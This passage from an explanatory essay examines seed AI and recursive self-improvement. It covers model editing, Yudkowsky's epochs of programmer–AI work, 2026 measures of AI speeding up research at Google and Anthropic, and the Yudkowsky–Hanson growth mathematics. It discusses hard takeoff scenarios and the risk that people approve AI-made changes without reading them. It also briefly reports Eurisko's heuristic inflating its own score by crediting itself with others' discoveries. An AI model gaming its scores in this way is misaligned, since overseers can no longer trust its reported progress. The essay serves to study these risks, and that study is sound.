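The list *u* is the change that ROME is meant to make to the output. The number *v* · *x*, found by multiplying matching entries of *v* and *x* and adding the results, determines how much of that change a given input receives.

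This also explains why edits have side effects. Suppose the password prompt produces the input (1, 0) and some unrelated fact produces (0.6, 0.8). If *v* is (1, 0), the password prompt receives the whole correction, but the unrelated fact receives 60% of it. If *v* is (1, −0.75), the password prompt still receives all of it and the unrelated fact receives none, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Real inputs have thousands of entries, and a network stores far too many facts to check each one. ROME is designed to limit the spillover, but it and other early methods still substantially damaged models' general abilities. AlphaEdit (2025) chooses corrections that leave a large sample of other inputs almost untouched. It and CrispEdit (2026) have greatly reduced the damage.

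Good editing does not always require good understanding. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where this kind of search locates a fact is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. They could often change the fact by editing weights in other layers.

Other methods suppress everything a model knows about a chosen topic, or push it toward a trait such as honesty by adding a pattern to its activations, much as Lindsey did. All of these methods remove, replace or adjust something specific. A seed AI would have to make a more ambitious edit and write a better way of reasoning into the weights, which none of them does. When developers want a network to reason better, they train it, which changes billions of weights in ways that nobody chose individually.

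### How much access is enough?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reportedly argued that an AI does not need full access to its own code to improve itself. Much of the material covered so far supports this. To test a modified copy of itself, an AI only needs to be able to make the copy and measure its performance. A language model can become more capable by writing itself better notes or building new software tools, without any change to its weights. People have likewise used notes and tools to become more capable for thousands of years, without being able to edit their brains.

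Partial access restricts what an AI can change. Notes and tools are of limited use to a system that cannot reason well enough to use them, and an AI that can alter only its notes cannot repair a flaw in its weights. But it may be able to avoid this limit by building a successor, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would have done. For example, it could use published methods to train a new network from scratch without opening its own files.

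Yudkowsky's argument can hold without full access, since he expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself anyway. The possibility that an AI could build a successor is a bigger problem for his argument, because the AI would need to understand how to make minds, and studying its own design is only one way to learn that. For a neural network it may not be the best way. The training program, the training data and the results of earlier experiments are probably more useful, and none of them is in the network's weights.

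## The early stages, when programmers do most of the work

An AI that could design minds would be a great help in building a seed AI, but nobody has one when the project begins. Yudkowsky called this a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to build the AI. Until the parts work together as a mind, the programmers can use only the narrow abilities of separate parts, none of which can think about the design. Once the parts do work together, the resulting mind is still weak and can understand only small pieces of itself, so it can offer little help early on, when most of the work remains.

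Programmers could get around this with a process that needs no intelligence, such as directed evolution, in which a computer makes random changes to a small module, scores the results and keeps the best. Yudkowsky considered this a larger step than an optimizing compiler, but asked why anyone building an AI would settle for unintelligent trial and error. His answer changed between 1999 and 2002.

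### An industry to carry the early work

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted an AI that would be worth paying for while it was still weak. It would start as an intelligent debugger for human programmers and later become part of the programming language, to give it some common sense. Information technology then made up half of capital spending in the United States, so he expected even a modest tool for cutting software costs to create an industry. Companies would improve the AI for their own reasons, volunteers would contribute more, and their computers would produce improvements that everyone could share.

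The plan required little intelligence at first. It describes Eurisko as the best existing example of a seed AI, and Yudkowsky thought that matching Eurisko would be enough for the first stages. This assessment was generous, because Eurisko's attempts to rewrite its own main loop had all produced bugs.

The later steps would apply the AI to its own code, starting with a self-optimizing compiler. Programmers would then document that code in a form the AI could understand, and the final steps would lead to "Elisson", an AI that would rewrite itself.

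Documentation is the most interesting step, because a program's text often doesn't reveal what its parts are for. For example, the programmers could note beside the fast name search that it needs an alphabetical list. A weak AI might never work this out, but it could check a proposed change against the note. However, the programmers would have to understand the design well enough to write such notes, and the AI would have to keep them accurate as it rewrote the code, which it could do reliably only if it already understood a good deal.

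After Yudkowsky turned to a small private team, he kept this plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he hoped.

### From programming to teaching

Yudkowsky described the private team's three stages in his August 2001 message on milestones. In the first stage, the team would try to reach general intelligence, and any self-modification would be unintelligent. Heuristics would improve other heuristics in the background, as they had in Eurisko, while the programmers built the machinery of thought.

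The programmers would begin by hand-writing a symbol for an idea as simple as "three billiard balls". They would work up to symbols such as "three sets of four billiard balls", and then try to write one for "number". Next they would delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and arrange the machinery so that the AI formed it again. In a harder version, they would put the AI in a simulated world where the idea was obviously useful and let it form the symbol without their help. As the AI's thoughts became more capable, the programmers could use them for jobs that hand-written code had done.

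In the second stage, the AI would use its general intelligence to modify itself. It would learn to understand its own design and translate itself from Flare, the planned programming language, into machine code of its own making. Yudkowsky insisted that the structure that kept the AI Friendly had to be complete by this point. From then on, the work would be more like teaching than programming.

In the third stage, people would use that teaching, possibly along with more computing power, to bring the AI's skills in design, cognition and "philosophy" up to human level. Yudkowsky expected this to go faster than the earlier stages, even if it took more human input in total, because a teacher can work at a higher level than a programmer. The stages overlapped, and he did not tie any of them to a hard takeoff, in which the AI would climb past human intelligence without further significant human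 input.

Developers of language models do most of the teaching first, but they do it through training rather than by writing symbols for concepts such as "three". This avoids the slow hand-building of Yudkowsky's first stage, but that stage would also have given the programmers detailed knowledge of the mind they were making. Today's AI developers and their systems mostly lack that knowledge.

### Four epochs of shared work

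The 2002 paper has no timetable. Yudkowsky instead divided the partnership between programmers and AI into four epochs, according to how much each contributes:

| Epoch | The AI's part | The programmers' part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up code, as an optimizing compiler does | All of the design |
| 2 | Improves a handful of components that it understands | Nearly all of the progress |
| 3 | Does a significant share of the work | Almost all of the creativity behind overall progress |
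| 4 | Makes roughly the same kinds of improvements as the programmers | Better improvements, or more time to make them |

In the second epoch, the AI's work on itself serves mainly to measure the project's progress and does not noticeably speed it up. By the third, the AI may depend on its own programming skill to keep functioning. Yudkowsky called development "strongly" programmer-dominated in the third epoch and "weakly" programmer-dominated in the fourth, where his list ends.

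At first, the AI would work on small parts of the code and depend on the programmers' measures of success. If the programmers ask for a faster sorting routine that gives the same results, the AI can compare candidates without knowing why anyone wants the list sorted. This only works if it is hard to score well without making the intended improvement. Eurisko's worth scores failed this test when one heuristic raised its own score by recording itself as the source of other heuristics' discoveries.

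Yudkowsky also wrote that programmers should not be permanently responsible for tuning the stored cores of the AI's concepts, which it would use to recognize, say, a butterfly. He thought relying on human programming there would cause pathologies. If the programmers felt tempted to step in, the AI's own deliberate reasoning could do the tuning instead, provided it was advanced enough.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a looser version of the same progression. He describes seed AI as a more sophisticated form of Turing's "child machine", a simple program that people would educate. Turing's machine might keep a fixed design and only accumulate knowledge, but a seed AI would also improve its own architecture. In the early stages, according to Bostrom, the improvements might come mainly from trial and error, acquiring information or the programmers' help. Later, the AI should understand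 its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms.

Bostrom puts understanding near the end of the process, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use whatever understanding it had as soon as it had any. Bostrom's version fits neural networks better, because training is largely trial and error on vast amounts of information and works even if the network understands nothing about itself. But his version makes self-understanding less important to early growth and doesn't explain how a system moves from trial and error to engineering.

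### One component through two rounds

Yudkowsky calls the AI's gradual takeover of its own design self-encapsulation. Before it begins, the programmers are the only cause of every component. When the AI improves a component, the AI becomes part of that component's cause, so a later improvement to the AI can lead to a better version of the component.

Suppose a young AI finds concepts in its memory by checking them one at a time, which takes 20 of every 100 seconds it spends thinking. The programmers ask it to make retrieval faster without missing anything. The AI replaces the one-by-one search with an index, which cuts the 20 seconds to 2. Thinking that used to take 100 seconds now takes 82, so the AI is about 22% faster.

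The programmers then improve the AI's ability to notice patterns in its own thinking. The AI returns to the retrieval code and notices that some concepts usually follow others. It starts to fetch the likely ones in advance, which cuts the 2 seconds to 1. The programmers did not touch the retrieval code in this second round, so it would have stayed the same if the AI had never been able to work on it.

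The second round also shows why self-encapsulation does little at first. Going from 82 seconds to 81 makes the AI only about 1% faster, which is unlikely to enable a third round. Yudkowsky made the same point more generally, writing that these secondary gains will be small compared with the programmers' direct gains while the AI has taken over only a few small components. The effect grows as the AI takes over more components. If its thinking consisted of 100 components that each took up 1% of its time, and one improvement by the programmers let it halve the time each one took, it would become twice as fast.

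Speed is the easiest gain to calculate, but other gains matter more because a faster AI can still miss the same possibilities. Yudkowsky expected the AI to need more intelligence for each deeper kind of change. It could first improve its acquired expertise, such as its knowledge of sorting routines. Improving a mental talent, such as its ability to spot analogies, would be harder, and improving the subsystems that produce its talents would be harder still. How far one improvement spread would depend on how much of the work at each level the AI had already taken over.

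Something like self-encapsulation now happens across generations of AI models. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, note that developers of the leading models routinely use AI to write training data and to judge other models' answers. An earlier model thus writes part of a later model's training data, and a better model can write better data for the next one. At the end of 2025, Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, thought that using AI to redesign its own architecture or rewrite its own code was still at an early stage.

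### How much of the work AI does in 2026

AI companies now publish figures that help place their work on Yudkowsky's scale, most commonly the share of their code that AI writes. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. The share of code changes with about that level of AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

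These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components of the work are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing 80% of the company's production code by June 2026, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from the same month, reports that the company's average engineer ships eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Favaro and Clark write that people still supply the goal for engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and that no AI can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself.

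Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, examined this figure on LessWrong. In the simplest model, every piece of work requires coding and other tasks in fixed proportions. If coding used to take up a fraction *p* of an engineer's time, and AI makes coding *s* times faster, output grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

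If *p* is one half, output can at most double, even if coding becomes instant, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. By the same arithmetic, output in the retrieval example could grow eightfold only if coding had previously taken at least seven eighths of the engineers' time. If it took less, they must now be writing more code for every hour of other work. They might, for instance, be testing many more ideas but finding good ones no more often than before. That would still be useful, but the gain would be much smaller than the increase in code.

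Staff surveys are not much more reliable. Long Yue (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Anthropic employees estimated their output with the model Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

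### An outside estimate

METR later spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did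 not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

Taken at face value, these numbers imply that AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI is responsible for 80% of the additional 1, which is 0.8 out of 2. The share would be about 18% if the new pace were 1.3, and about 53% if it were 3. AI was already helping during the earlier period, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

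Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and allowed that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

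### Which epoch is this?

Google's findings fit the strongly programmer-dominated epoch well. AI does a significant share of the work, but people guide most of it, and the whole process is not much faster.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. The term here covers any AI that helps researchers design, train or debug its successors, so it would include Yudkowsky's second epoch, in which the AI's contribution barely matters. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a run of four model releases in about five weeks, and a lab can release models faster without its research speeding up as much. Google may have seen a real change since October,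 but the interview gives no measurement to compare with the earlier one.

Anthropic is harder to place. Even if AI accounts for around 40% of the company's pace, people could still supply almost all of the creativity, because a tool can double a creative person's speed without having any ideas of its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. This still puts the company closer to strong than to weak programmer dominance. Weak dominance has probably begun in some narrower tasks, since Favaro and Clark report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment.

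Yudkowsky suggested that programmers might stay ahead in the final epoch because they had more time, either because there were many of them or the AI was slow. The opposite has happened. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to keep track of it. People can now stay ahead only by being better at something, and Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy.

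The AI in these figures also differs from the one in Yudkowsky's early epochs, which was to be a primitive mind able to manage only small parts. Claude and Gemini are highly capable across many subjects but still do not drive their own development. The reason is therefore not the general lack of intelligence that the chicken-and-egg problem describes.

### The case for keeping people involved

Yudkowsky thought a successful project would outgrow the phase in which programmers do most of the work. Weston and Foerster argue that developers should deliberately keep people in the process. Their goal, which they call "co-improvement," is for people and AI to do AI research together and improve each other's understanding. They want AI companies, which already build benchmarks and training data for coding, to do the same for research collaboration, covering everything from choosing a problem to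 analyzing why an experiment failed.

Weston and Foerster first argue that people and AI should find the next major advances in AI sooner together than AI would alone, because the two are currently good at different things. Major advances have usually combined a new method with new data, and researchers went through many dead ends to find such combinations. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs.

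They also argue that co-improvement is safer. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" in a way that ignores human needs. People who take part in each round can see where the research is going and redirect it. AI could also help them find flaws in its own design.

The safety argument depends on people understanding the research they take part in. If they approve changes they have no time to read, they are involved only in name, and judging by the figures from Wilmers and colleagues, this already seems to be a danger. Training AI to explain its work to researchers, as Weston and Foerster propose, might help.

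The speed argument is also limited in a more basic way, because it comes from a position paper with no experiment comparing joint and autonomous research, and it holds only while people contribute something that AI can't. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and the joint research they propose would hasten this. Once AI has overtaken people, waiting for them would slow the work, and a company that kept them involved for safety could fall behind one that didn't.

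## The point at which self-improvement sustains itself

Yudkowsky's scale of shared work ends with the programmers still ahead of the AI. Open-ended self-improvement comes after that and no longer depends on the programmers. By 1998 he was arguing that a seed AI could reach this stage, in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson that soon became mathematical. Researchers now try to measure how close AI development is to reaching it.

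### Weak and strong self-improvement

The 2002 paper splits any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the content grows while the improver stays much the same. Human culture is one of Yudkowsky's examples. Each discovery makes others easier, so knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. Another example is the evolution of our ancestors, in which new genes made further genes possible while natural selection worked as before.

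In strong self-improvement, the gains make the system better at improving itself. A seed AI that found a better way to form concepts would use it when it next worked on its own design. Ordinary learning is only weak self-improvement because it doesn't change the mind's low-level machinery, as Yudkowsky told Goertzel in 2002.

This distinction undermines predictions in both directions. Culture grew exponentially because it had a powerful and constant improver from the start, the human brain. A seed AI would start with a very weak improver, so its growth might be slower than exponential at first, then faster later because the improver would no longer be constant.

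### Ladders and dominoes

Yudkowsky divided the approach to open-ended self-improvement into four more epochs, which run from sparse to recursive:

1. The AI has a fixed set of routines and applies them everywhere. Once it has used them up, it stops, as an optimizing compiler does.
2. The AI searches for improvements. More computing power finds more of them, but the cost rises exponentially for a linear gain, and the kinds of improvement it can find stay limited.
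3. The AI can always see many possible improvements, though perhaps minor ones. Only the programmers' work makes it intelligent enough to see new kinds.
4. The AI's own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds.

If each further improvement in the second epoch required ten times as much computation as the last, a thousandfold increase in computing power would yield only three more improvements. Open-ended self-improvement would follow the fourth epoch, once the system could do reliably what it had previously done only sometimes.

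He compared this to climbing a ladder and toppling dominoes. On the ladder, self-improvement continues if the view from one rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next. With dominoes, a light push can bring down one or the whole row, depending on how they are arranged. In both comparisons, the size of any single improvement matters less than what it triggers.

In 2001, Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean a largely unaided climb that does not stop until the AI has well surpassed human intelligence. Such a takeoff requires open-ended self-improvement to go a long way. In 2002 he wrote that nobody knew where the threshold was or how fast progress would be beyond it. But he thought a long pause at human level was unlikely, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if every route to further progress closed at exactly that level.

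### The exchange with Hanson

On 8 September 1998, the day after announcing his page on seed AI, Yudkowsky debated the technology's prospects with Hanson on a mailing list. He predicted "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added computing power. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence would either make the AI efficient enough to sustain its self-improvement or fall short of that.

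Yudkowsky was replying to Hanson, who had pointed out that human intelligence, if it includes everything people know and can do, had been growing for a long time. Hanson drew three lessons from this history. First, people try the easy, valuable improvements first, which counteracts the advantage of being smarter later. Second, growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together rather than one creature improving itself. Third, easy big wins are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small improvements. Hanson saw similar lessons in attempts to write AI programs, and he asked why an isolated seed AI would find a long stream of big wins.

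Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because evolution had improved humans, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He also read the history differently, seeing long periods of stability broken by leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons (early modern humans in Europe). He thought AI research had mostly failed, with a few big successes such as Eurisko.

Two days later, Hanson offered a test. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the insight behind general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. That is true, but it partly supports Hanson's point, because a student spends those years learning the many smaller ideas needed to use the two sentences.

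Hanson's other objection that day was probably his best. The leaps in human history had raised the rate of growth, he said, but not the level all at once. The number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. This history made faster growth in the future plausible, but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky replied that evolution had raised human intelligence, which then raised culture and population, but that intelligence had never raised itself. For a seed AI he wrote

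*y*′ = P(*y*),

which means that the rate of progress, *y*′, depends on the level already reached, *y*. He then said he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow this equation. He had meant it only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies.

Hanson translated the argument into a fuller model, which *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes and answers on 1 October. It has three quantities. *P* is power, meaning raw computing speed. *O* is optimization, the speed and size of the code. *I* is intelligence, the ability to do interesting things with code or invent new technology. Each has its own improvement function, A, B or C, and the AI divides its time between them in fractions *a*, *b* and *c*:

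*P*′ = *a* × A(*P*, *O*, *I*)

*O*′ = *b* × B(*P*, *O*, *I*)

*I*′ = *c* × C(*P*, *O*, *I*)

Yudkowsky agreed, with one reservation. A weak AI might be able to design chips but not better ones than people already had, so an ability does not always produce an improvement. He therefore assumed that computing power would stay constant, or keep doubling every eighteen months through human effort, until the AI was far more intelligent. In the meantime, the AI would alternate between raising its intelligence and optimizing its code, switching whenever it got stuck. If it got stuck on both and still could not design better chips, it had reached a "triple bottleneck".

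Holding power and optimization constant, he described the gains in intelligence as a series:

first gain = C(*P*, *O*, *I*)

second gain = C(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain)

third gain = C(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain + second gain)

and so on. The total improvement is the sum of the gains. He presumed that this sum was finite, and called a small total a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough.

Hanson had expected an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, not just a description of one as a logical possibility. Yudkowsky answered that for "any reasonable function" *f*, solving *y*′ = *f*(*y*) gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either fade or sustain themselves.

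### Adding up the gains

Suppose that a first gain of size *d* triggers a second gain *k* times as large, which triggers a third gain *k* times as large as the second. The total is

S = *d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + *k*³*d* + …

Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *k*S = S − *d*. When *k* is below 1, this gives S = *d*/(1 − *k*). When *k* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total has no limit.

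| *k* | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0*d* | 2.0*d* | 2*d* |
| 0.9 | 6.5*d* | 9.9*d* | 10*d* |
| 1 | 10*d* | 50*d* | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9*d* | 1,164*d* | None |

Total improvement is finite when *k* is below 1 and unlimited when *k* is 1 or more, but this threshold does not separate flat growth from sharp growth. At exactly 1, the AI improves forever by the same amount each round. Just below 1, the total can still be very large. At *k* = 0.99, it is 100 times the first gain, which might well count as a breakthrough by Yudkowsky's 1998 definition.

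In practice, *k* would probably change from round to round. If Hanson was right that the easy gains come first, *k* would tend to fall, and an AI that started with *k* well above 1 could still get stuck. Yudkowsky replied to a similar objection in February 1999. He argued that improvements run out when a constant intelligence examines the same problem again and again, and that even a slight increase in intelligence would break most bottlenecks. He acknowledged that he could not know this about an AI, because he had seen it only around current levels of intelligence. He assumed that it held everywhere for lack of a better-supported alternative.

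### Between flat and sharp

We can check the claim about curves with a simple family of functions, *y*′ = *y*^*p*. The exponent *p* determines how strongly the current level, *y*, affects the rate of progress, *y*′. When *p* is 0, the level makes no difference. When *p* is 1, doubling the level doubles the rate, and when *p* is 2, doubling the level quadruples it.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by *y*^*p* and integrate. If *y* starts at 1 and *p* is not 1, the result is

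*y*^(1 − *p*) = 1 + (1 − *p*)*t*.

When *p* is below 1, the right side grows forever, and so does *y*. When *p* is above 1, the right side shrinks and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*p* − 1), when *y* becomes infinite. When *p* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential *e*^*t*.

| *p* | Solution | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 | *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + *t* | 1.9 | 2.0 | 11 |
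| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | *e*^*t* | 2.5 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | 100 | None |

Only the last curve blows up, and none of the others levels off. Even at *p* = −1, where each gain makes the next one slower, *y* eventually passes any level. A curve levels off only if the rate of progress approaches zero at some ceiling, as in *y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*/100), where growth stops near 100. The 1998 claim is therefore false as stated, since reasonable functions give steady growth. Exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, but every value below 1 also gives lasting growth without a blow-up.

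Yudkowsky's message contains a counterexample of its own. For progress at constant intelligence he wrote *t*′ = *t*, where *t* stands for technology rather than time, and noted that it gives "the exponential growth we all know and love". If technology also raised intelligence, he thought a more realistic equation was *t*′ = *e*^*t*. Writing T for technology and *s* for time, to avoid confusion, and starting from T = 0:

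dT/d*s* = *e*^T

*e*^(−T) dT = d*s*

1 − *e*^(−T) = *s*

T = −log(1 − *s*)

T becomes infinite at *s* = 1. Yudkowsky gave the solution as −log(−*t*), which is the same curve with time measured so that T becomes infinite at *t* = 0. Yet if the whole process takes a year, T has reached only about 17 with one second left.

It is unclear why he chose *e*^*t*. He assumed that intelligence equals technology and sets the growth rate of technology, which would suggest *t*′ = *t* × *t*, or *p* = 2. That equation also reaches infinity in finite time, so his conclusion still holds, but it follows from the assumptions about feedback rather than from a general fact about curves.

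Ten years later, in a comment on *Sustained strong recursion*, he described "adding a recursion" as taking a curve *y* = *F*(*t*) and rewriting it as d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), so that progress depends on the level reached instead of the date. This turns an exponential curve into his equation from 1998 and a straight line into ordinary exponential growth. He accepted that most AIs would not take off, and that a process could be stuck "for a billion years" if *F* was flat or bounded. Hanson answered that it was an open question which AIs would add such a recursion.

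*Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates steady growth with an investor who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the income. The holding grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 17 years. A self-optimizing compiler, by contrast, is like someone who buys a single bond and never reinvests.

Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a weaker claim than his 1998 message. According to LessWrong's rerun of the essay, a process turned on itself "should" either flatline or take off, and is very unlikely to grow at anything like a human pace. The shape of the growth curve alone cannot settle this claim. The LessWrong essay *Why AI may not foom* points out that rabbit populations and bank balances both grow exponentially, but slowly enough for people to understand and control.

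That essay also interprets the exponent by ranking possible improvements by how much they deliver for the effort, then grouping them into tiers that each double the quality of the AI's software. If each tier is twice as hard as the last, an AI twice as capable completes it in the same time, and growth is exponential. If each tier is three times as hard as the last, the doublings take 1 year, then 1.5, then 2.25. If each is only one and a half times as hard, they take 1 year, then 0.75, then about 0.56, and infinitely many would fit into four years.

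### Improvement in finite steps

In practice, no AI can complete infinitely many rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky noted in 1998 that an AI works in finite steps, but relied on equations that assume continuous change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works out how much difference that assumption makes.

Take *p* = 2, which blows up in continuous time, and let each round add the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the levels are

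1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442.

This is much faster than exponential growth. If each round takes a month, the AI improves more than three-millionfold in five months, but the improvement is still finite after any number of months. Ord proves that improvement can become infinite in a finite time only if the "generation time", his term for the length of a round, shrinks fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

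Generation times probably have a minimum. An AI can redesign its own prompts and tools in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such a narrow loop to run out quickly, and a new model takes months to train. If the generation time stops falling while each round still improves the AI by a constant percentage, growth becomes exponential, a steady course that the 1998 claim left out. Ord considers a four-phase path plausible: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI takes over the research, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

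None of this makes rapid self-improvement safe. Ord observes that a tenfold speedup would produce a decade's worth of progress each year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

The choice of measure also affects how sharp growth looks. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which they have improved exponentially. Only a true blow-up appears as a blow-up on both scales.

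### The nuclear pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 defense of the idea, Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He illustrated the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. He no longer claimed that the curve of self-improvement had to be either flat or sharp.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* was the average number of new neutrons that each one led to. Several times the neutron count rose and then leveled off. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the count kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

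The growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same *k* can produce growth rates that differ by a factor of 1,200, depending on how long a round takes. *Why AI may not foom* criticizes the chain-reaction model for offering little insight into the time scale of self-improvement, and the pile illustrates this problem.

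Yudkowsky said that he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. He used it to set out three positions:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1):** Returns diminish so fast that reinvestment adds almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 units of mental work yield a gain equal to their base-10 logarithm, which is 3. Reinvesting the gain raises it only to 3.0013, and another round adds less than a millionth.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1):** AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would double every month to every year.
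- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, without delays):** One AI quickly becomes far more intelligent by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, with no need to build new chip factories first.

Yudkowsky argued from evolution that an intelligence explosion was likely. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder for evolution to produce. Humans had also made all their progress since then without being able to use it to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own.

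He called the comparison between species heavily oversimplified. It is some evidence against a fizzle, at least up to the human level, but much weaker evidence for an explosion. *Why AI may not foom* adds that better brains may owe a lot to factors besides better mental software, such as more and denser neurons and the extra calories from cooking. An AI rewriting its code on fixed hardware could improve only its software. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood thinking well enough to calculate the returns the way Fermi had calculated when his pile would go critical.

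### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming vastly more intelligent than people rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

One of his targets is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which models the rate of improvement as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

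Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that optimization power is proportional to its level, *y*. Its growth rate is then proportional to *y*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *p* depends on how recalcitrance changes with *y*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *p* is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*y*, *p* is 2 and *y* reaches infinity in finite time. If recalcitrance rises with *y*, *p* is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential.

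Bostrom based his case for falling recalcitrance on the historical pace of improvement in hardware and software, assuming that intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies, according to an online summary of his paper, that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware over the last fifty years. If each increase in computing power has brought a smaller increase in intelligence, recalcitrance has been rising.

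This objection is strong against Bostrom's assumption but weaker against self-improvement in general. How fast intelligence has grown depends on how one measures it, as with chess programs. The record for hardware also does not establish what better algorithms can do. And rising recalcitrance rules out a blow-up only if optimization power grows no faster than *y*. If an AI can both improve its algorithms and run more copies of itself, the research effort may grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty.

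### Would anyone notice the threshold?

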